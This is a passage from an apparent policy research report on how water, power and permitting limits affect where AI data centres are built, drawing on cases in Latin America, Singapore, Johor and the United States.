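The main objection to all these rules is that companies will build elsewhere and the host country will grow more slowly. The government of Madrid, the region with 54% of Spain's data centre capacity, made this case in September 2025 against an earlier version of the national decree. It said the decree would make grid connections depend on environmental duties that no other EU country imposes, which would deter projects and slow investment (Comunidad de Madrid (2025)). The central government has continued with the decree, and its August 2026 draft would require data centres to reach class A, the top class of a planned European label, for both energy and water, according to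 its press release on digital.gob.es (2026).

Singapore gives the best evidence for the objection that rules drive investment away, since a pause there sent investment across the strait to Johor. But a pause blocks new projects entirely, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a water limit or a metering rule. Latin America's data centre capacity grew by 41.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, faster than in any other region, according to figures from the property consultancy CBRE reported by TeleSemana. New York's pause came later, so it cannot explain this growth. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that American opposition may still push companies towards Latin America in search of "a more pliant environment". If so, governments there have more room to set terms than they did a few years ago. Americas Quarterly's *Latin America’s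 Data Center Gold Rush* urges them to define the rules to get the best terms from the boom.

Some of the rules also cost little to meet. Akinade and colleagues cite a switch to dry cooling in California that saved 12.9 million litres a month and raised total costs by 0.7%. Almost all of Chile's 36 operating data centres must predate the January 2026 decree, so the stricter thresholds did not keep them out. Chile was still approving projects in April 2026, when a complex in Santiago got its permit, according to Latin America Advisor's *What Does the Future Hold for Data Centers in Chile?* (2026).

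Supporters of strict rules reply that clear ones cost less than a lawsuit after approval. Google's projects are a rough test of this. In Cerrillos the authorities approved the first design in seven months without public comments, and seven years after the filing the company had still not built anything. In Uruguay the fuller review of the second design also took about seven months, and construction began in August 2024. The comparison is biased towards the fuller review, because Google had given up water cooling in Uruguay by then, but the review clearly did not slow the project much.

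Pecém may become a more expensive example. A full impact study would have added perhaps six months of review for Omnia, plus the time to write the study. If the prosecutors win their urgent request, Omnia could have a finished building that it cannot open.

The American figures support the same conclusion but are less precise. Sultana and Ahmed cite estimates that local opposition delayed or cancelled $156 billion of data centre projects in 2025 and about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These totals combine short delays with cancellations, and some residents would have objected under any rules. Neither side has a study comparing similar places with strict and loose rules, so the cases for and against clear rules both rest on a few projects.

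| Rule | Who enforces it | Where it has been tested | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening by water and power | Environmental authority | Cerrillos | Failing: diesel and cable thresholds let Google's new design skip review |
| Cumulative assessment | Basin authority or grid operator | Santiago, Brazil's grid | Missing for Santiago's water; in force for Brazil's grid |
| Temporary pause | Permit office | Singapore | Stopped approvals for a time, but investment moved to Johor |
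| Metered public reporting | Utility or water authority | Querétaro | First figures due in 2027 |
| Conditions on the water source | Water supplier | Johor, Batam | Johor granted 29% of the treated water requested; Batam has ordered desalination plants |
| Tariffs and connection terms | Regulator and grid operator | Brazil | Deposits required; effect on speculative requests not yet clear |
| Conditions on tax breaks or loans | Tax authority or lender | Redata | Benefits waiting for a decree; Pecém has another route to tax relief |
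| Pledges to replace water | Nobody | MexDC | Under discussion |

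## Do these disputes change where AI is trained and run?

Local limits on water and power have changed how some companies cool, supply and size their data centres, but seldom which country they build in. Singapore is the clearest exception. After it paused new data centres in 2019, much of the growth went to Malaysia and Indonesia. Campaigners and some analysts think American opposition is now similarly pushing projects towards Latin America, but the evidence is weak.

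### What companies look for in a site

A developer mainly needs a lot of electricity soon. A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A plot beside a substation with spare capacity can therefore be worth more than one with cheaper power but no transmission line.

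Qu and colleagues estimated the cost of building a data centre, excluding servers, in more than 4,000 regions of the world. For sites that buy power from the grid, energy problems such as congested grids and high prices add $1.06 to $1.38 per watt in Europe and North America. Poor fibre links add up to about $0.18 per watt, mostly in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Land and water add less than $0.52 per watt, even in North Africa and Latin America.

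TikTok's site at Pecém will cost about $50 per watt, including its computers. A company spending that much is unlikely to avoid a dry region to save 50 cents per watt, so water scarcity probably affects the choice of site mainly when an authority refuses to supply the water. Water adds more to the cost of sites that generate their own electricity, as much as $1.50 per watt in western Asia.

Customers, tax and regulation also affect where companies build. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract the reasons for site choices from company reports, policy documents and news coverage of six American firms. Amazon follows its customers and builds in the widest range of places. Microsoft and Oracle expand where regulation and tax incentives suit them, and Google and Meta look for renewable power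 and good network connections. These are publicly stated reasons and may omit less flattering ones. North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region together account for more than 90% of the firms' projected AI capacity.

Finally, the company must be able to import the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Every AI project whose chips were publicly known used American designs. A country with plenty of power can therefore lose a project if the US government withholds an export licence, as Omnia's lenders feared in Brazil.

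### How far away can the computers be?

Training does not have to be near users, so it can go almost anywhere that has enough power and can import the chips. The operator can then copy the finished model to other sites. But few power networks in the Global South will soon be able to supply hundreds of megawatts to a single site, so this flexibility mostly favours places that already have spare capacity.

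The time a signal takes to travel limits how far inference can be from its users. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for a request to reach the computers and the answer to return. A round trip through fibre takes 0.01 milliseconds per kilometre, cables run about 20% longer than the straight line, and processing takes 5 milliseconds. The computers can therefore be up to about 7,900 kilometres away:

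95 ms ÷ (0.01 ms/km × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

Querétaro is about 1,400 kilometres from Dallas, so data takes about 17 milliseconds to make the round trip, and Mexican data centres could easily serve Texas. São Paulo is about 7,650 kilometres from the data centres of Northern Virginia, just within the 100-millisecond limit, while Santiago, at about 8,100 kilometres, is just outside it. Halving the limit to 50 milliseconds would cut the maximum distance to 3,750 kilometres.

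The model assumes that 25% of the work on AI servers can run anywhere and at any time of day, 70% can move within the 100-millisecond limit, and 5%, such as the control of robots, must stay close to users.

*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) describes several obstacles to moving inference besides distance. An AI agent may exchange many messages with other systems before it answers, and twenty round trips at 95 milliseconds each add almost two seconds. In a long conversation, the server keeps intermediate results in memory, and a server elsewhere would have to compute them again. Data protection law may forbid the move, or the distant site may be full. A job such as summarising a company's archive overnight has few of these problems. Luo and Yang tested their ideas in a simplified simulation, so they do not estimate how much real work could move.

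Governments in the Global South therefore have less bargaining power over training and overnight work than over other kinds of computing, because they compete for it with any country that has spare electricity. When Qu and colleagues modelled moving delayed projects to the cheapest suitable places, nearly 90% of the relocated capacity came from the United States and Europe. Canada received 47% of that capacity in the scenario with slow AI growth and 29% in the one with fast growth. The Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America took much of the rest. The model leaves out data security and places no limits on moving data or data centres across borders.

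A place near a large, crowded market can ask for more from data centre developers because it has fewer rivals. Johor has this advantage with Singapore, and Querétaro could have it with Texas. Computing for a country's own hospitals or factories may also need to stay in the country, though much of it could run in smaller data centres. *InFactPlanner* (2026), a paper on planning AI data centres, describes a likely future with very large sites for training and inference, and many small and medium-sized sites for inference near users. Spreading the load this way would make it easier for local networks to supply.

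### What companies do when they meet a limit

Nine disputes are documented well enough to compare: Cerrillos and Lampa in Chile, Canelones in Uruguay, Querétaro in Mexico, Pecém in Brazil, Visakhapatnam in India, Johor in Malaysia, Batam in Indonesia, and Cape Town. The counts in the table add up to 11 because Google responded in two ways in both Cerrillos and Canelones.

| Response | Where | Disputes (of nine) |
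|---|---|---|
| Change the cooling | Google gave up evaporative cooling at Cerrillos and Canelones | 2 |
| Use another water source | Johor is turning to treated wastewater; Batam's authorities have ordered desalination plants | 2 |
| Build near a substation | The Lampa developer's cable is short enough to avoid triggering a review | 1 |
| File again under new rules | Google at Cerrillos | 1 |
| Shrink | Google at Canelones, to a third of the original capacity | 1 |
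| Move to another district or country | None | 0 |
| Wait | Finished buildings in Querétaro lack power; an appeal has suspended the Cape Town approval | 2 |
| Carry on as planned | Pecém and Visakhapatnam | 2 |

Companies have good reasons to stay when a dispute begins. By then they have usually bought the land and spent years negotiating for power, and changing the cooling system costs little by comparison. ZDATA, a Chinese operator in Johor, told Reuters that it runs its data centre entirely on treated wastewater, AsiaOne reports. Some changes also spread to other sites. Akinade and colleagues describe Microsoft's designs that use no water for cooling as a direct response to water limits, and a company can use such a design anywhere.

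The table lists no moves, partly because moves are harder to find in public records. A company that stays and fights leaves permits, court files and press reports, but one that gives up on a site after the water utility privately refuses to supply it may leave no public record. The true share of moves is therefore probably higher than zero.

The data from Richardson and colleagues are broader but have the same gap. They found reports of setbacks, including delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers, at 12% of the 775 projects they collected up to the third quarter of 2024. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, or a shortage of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. Russia had the highest rate, at 36%, followed by Malaysia. Comparing countries can mislead, because companies may not announce projects where the grid is very unreliable.

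### From Singapore to Johor and Batam

Singapore approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of computing capacity on state-owned industrial land in the five years before February 2021, up from 307 MW in the previous five years. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question, the government responded to this growth by pausing the release of state land for data centres and their development on land it had already released. It gave the industry's heavy use of water and electricity as the reason and told companies about the pause in 2019.

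By 2021 Singapore had more than 70 data centres with about 1,000 MW of capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The ministry had finished its review and said it would be more selective about new data centres. A pilot round of applications opened in July 2022, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022), a notice from IMDA, the digital economy regulator. Four winners received around 80 MW between them, according to The Star's *South-East Asia emerges as global data centre hot spot* (2024).

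In the second round, which ended in August 2026, Singapore received more than 20 proposals and provisionally gave 50 MW to each of four operators, according to the economic development agency's fact sheet *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (EDB, 2026). Singapore will consider another round in 18 to 24 months. The two rounds total 280 MW, a little over a third of what it approved in the five years to 2021, so in effect a low cap has replaced the pause.

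Companies went to Singapore's neighbours instead. In the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 MW of data centre capacity in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Batam followed on a smaller scale. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a rapid migration to both places, and *APPD Market Report Article*, by the property consultancy JLL, calls them satellites of the Singapore market.

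Singapore encouraged some of this by signing economic partnerships and pointing companies to special zones in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, according to Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. These places are not fully separate from Singapore's own resources. Akinade and colleagues note that Singapore depends on Malaysia for part of its water under an agreement that expires in 2061.

If Singapore had kept approving 768 MW of data centres every five years instead of pausing, it would have approved about 1,075 MW between mid-2019 and mid-2026, roughly 800 MW more than the 280 MW it did award. If all of that shortfall moved to Johor, the pause would explain 72% of the capacity now operating there, but only 19% of the total operating, under construction and planned.

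This estimate may be too low, because approvals were growing quickly before the pause. If they had grown by a factor of 2.5 again, Singapore would have approved about 1,900 MW in five years, more than Johor now operates. But Singapore is short of land, so growth at that rate was unlikely.

Other evidence suggests that the pause explains the start of Johor's boom better than its continuation. The rating agency Moody's said that Malaysia had benefited directly from the pause (The Star's *Moody's Ratings*, 2024). When the Dutch operator Yondr announced a 200 MW site in Johor, its head cited land shortages in surrounding markets (iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*).

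However, a campus of several hundred megawatts would have been hard to fit into Singapore under any policy. PwC, the consultancy, describes Singapore and Malaysia as a connected cluster. Singapore has the customers and network connections, and Malaysia has room for larger, power-hungry sites. Johor also kept attracting projects after electricity prices for data centres rose by 10 to 15%. A credit rating firm's director told EdgeProp that Johor's proximity to Singapore was still the main factor in choosing a location, rather than cost.

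Johor now has limits of its own, and an analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that enquiries about Thailand were rising. Johor's limits may in turn be pushing demand to Thailand, but operators had already committed around $9 billion there by autumn 2024, a year before Johor announced its ban on Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centres.

Malaysia's national limits may also change which kind of computing takes place there. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that the country had restricted new data centres unrelated to AI for nearly two years to protect the grid and water supply, according to *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center* in jssezmonitor, a newsletter about the Johor-Singapore economic zone. If the restriction works as described, AI projects have been replacing ordinary cloud storage rather than moving elsewhere.

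### What 603 American restrictions did

Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 local restrictions on data centres in 445 American counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. Many are temporary pauses on new applications. Of the 445 counties, 256 had no data centre project on record, so their councils were mostly acting in advance.

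Miklian matched the restrictions to a list of 2,191 projects and examined the 898 with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of these, a local government in the same county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Builders had started work on 18 of the 110 (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

This gap exaggerates the effect, because companies announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026 and had little time to start building them. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap fell to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more, so the restrictions may have had no effect on construction.

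The cancellation figures are also hard to interpret. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22%) and 71 of the other 788 (9%), but only eight of the 24 cancellations clearly came after the restriction. Ten came before it, and six came in the same month.

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organised, but found the opposite. Where opposition was recorded before the restriction, 17 of 71 projects had started, compared with one of 39 where none was recorded. One possible reason is that residents organise in response to a permit application, and a pause on new applications then comes too late to stop that project. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, paused new applications for data centres of 20 MW or more in March 2026 and let two projects already in permitting continue.

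The data have other weaknesses. Miklian matched projects and restrictions by county, even though a city's rule applies only within that city. The list's compilers had also marked 234 of the 603 restrictions for further checking. Public opinion is much clearer. On 3 November 2026, voters in eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centres and took the restrictive side on all of them, with 60% to 88% of the vote.

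### Do refused American projects move south?

The critics cite two trends to support their claim that opposition is pushing investors south. Protests and lawsuits are multiplying in the United States and Europe, according to *El mundo rechaza la construcción masiva de data centers* (2026), an article in the Colombian publication Desde Abajo, while governments in the south offer generous tax breaks and large areas of land. Both trends are real, but they could occur without one causing the other. Showing a link would require finding projects that lost a site in the north and then found one in the south, and no well-documented example has emerged.

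The timing gives the argument little support. Most American restrictions date from 2026, but Microsoft announced its Querétaro investment in 2020 and Casa dos Ventos announced the Pecém project in 2024. However, American opposition began before the formal restrictions. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that this opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Some developers may have started looking abroad then.

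A developer refused permission in one place also has easier options than leaving the country. About 86% of American counties had no recorded restriction by October 2026. In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project when local authorities blocked the rezoning it needed, then in 2024 announced a revised project in the same area. Building in another American county also avoids chip licences. In the model by Qu and colleagues, most of the capacity that leaves the United States goes to Canada.

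The best reason to expect data centres to move south is that North America has little spare capacity. Koyama and colleagues report that less than 3% of North American data centre space was vacant in 2025 and that customers had leased over 90% of new capacity before it opened. A company that loses a site there cannot easily rent another. Mexico is close enough to serve American users, but its grid is short of capacity. The Pecém data centre is a poor example of displacement because it is not meant for American or European users.

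### Opposition compared with power, money and chips

Delays in getting power seem to hold back more capacity than local opposition does. Qu and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15% of the world's data centre capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030, even after companies and utilities expand networks and build on-site generation. In Miklian's data on early restrictions, 14 of 898 projects (1.6%) were cancelled in the same month as a restriction or later. Counting all 24 cancellations raises the share to 2.7%.

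One of these numbers is a modelled share of world capacity, and the other is a count of American projects. The count misses projects that companies never announced because they expected opposition, and more of the 2026 projects may yet fail. Projects often fail or run late for several reasons at once. According to AsiaOne, JLL estimates that 57% of data centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, and lists residents' objections among the causes, along with grid connections and equipment.

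Money became a tighter limit in late 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and wondered whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Opposition to data centres may therefore already be making them harder to finance.

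The fall is too recent to have visibly affected construction in the Global South. If it lasts, developers without a customer or a grid connection will probably suffer first. The rating agency Fitch had already warned in August that speculative projects in Asia were vulnerable to delays, rising costs and changes in regulation, BusinessToday reports. Ceará's second phase, which still needed a developer in November, may be harder to finance than the building TikTok has contracted.

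Chip licences can affect a whole country at once. They held up Omnia's loan within weeks, while more than a year of complaints and a lawsuit had not stopped work at Pecém. But an American official can reverse a licensing decision just as quickly, while a full substation may stay full for years. Local opposition usually affects what a company builds on a single plot, which matters a great deal to residents but has much less effect on the world's supply of computing.

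### How to trace a project that moves

To find out whether limits push projects elsewhere, researchers would have to track developers rather than sites. For each refused or withdrawn application, they would need the parent company, the megawatts requested, the intended use, the reason the application failed, and the developer's next application anywhere in the world. Grid operators have some of this information in their connection queues, but many applicants use subsidiaries or code names, as Google did in Uruguay. Regulators could require applicants to name their parent company.

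Researchers would also need to compare places that adopted a limit with similar places that did not, before and after the change. Otherwise they could mistake general growth in demand for displacement. They would need figures on how data centres are used as well, because a region can gain megawatts of capacity for ordinary cloud storage without gaining any AI computing.

Singapore's second round is a good test of whether rejected projects move elsewhere. At least 17 proposals failed in August 2026, and Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. If the Singapore authorities published the list they hold of applicants and the capacity each wanted, anyone could check in two years how many of the rejected projects had moved to Johor, Batam or Thailand, and how many had not been built at all.
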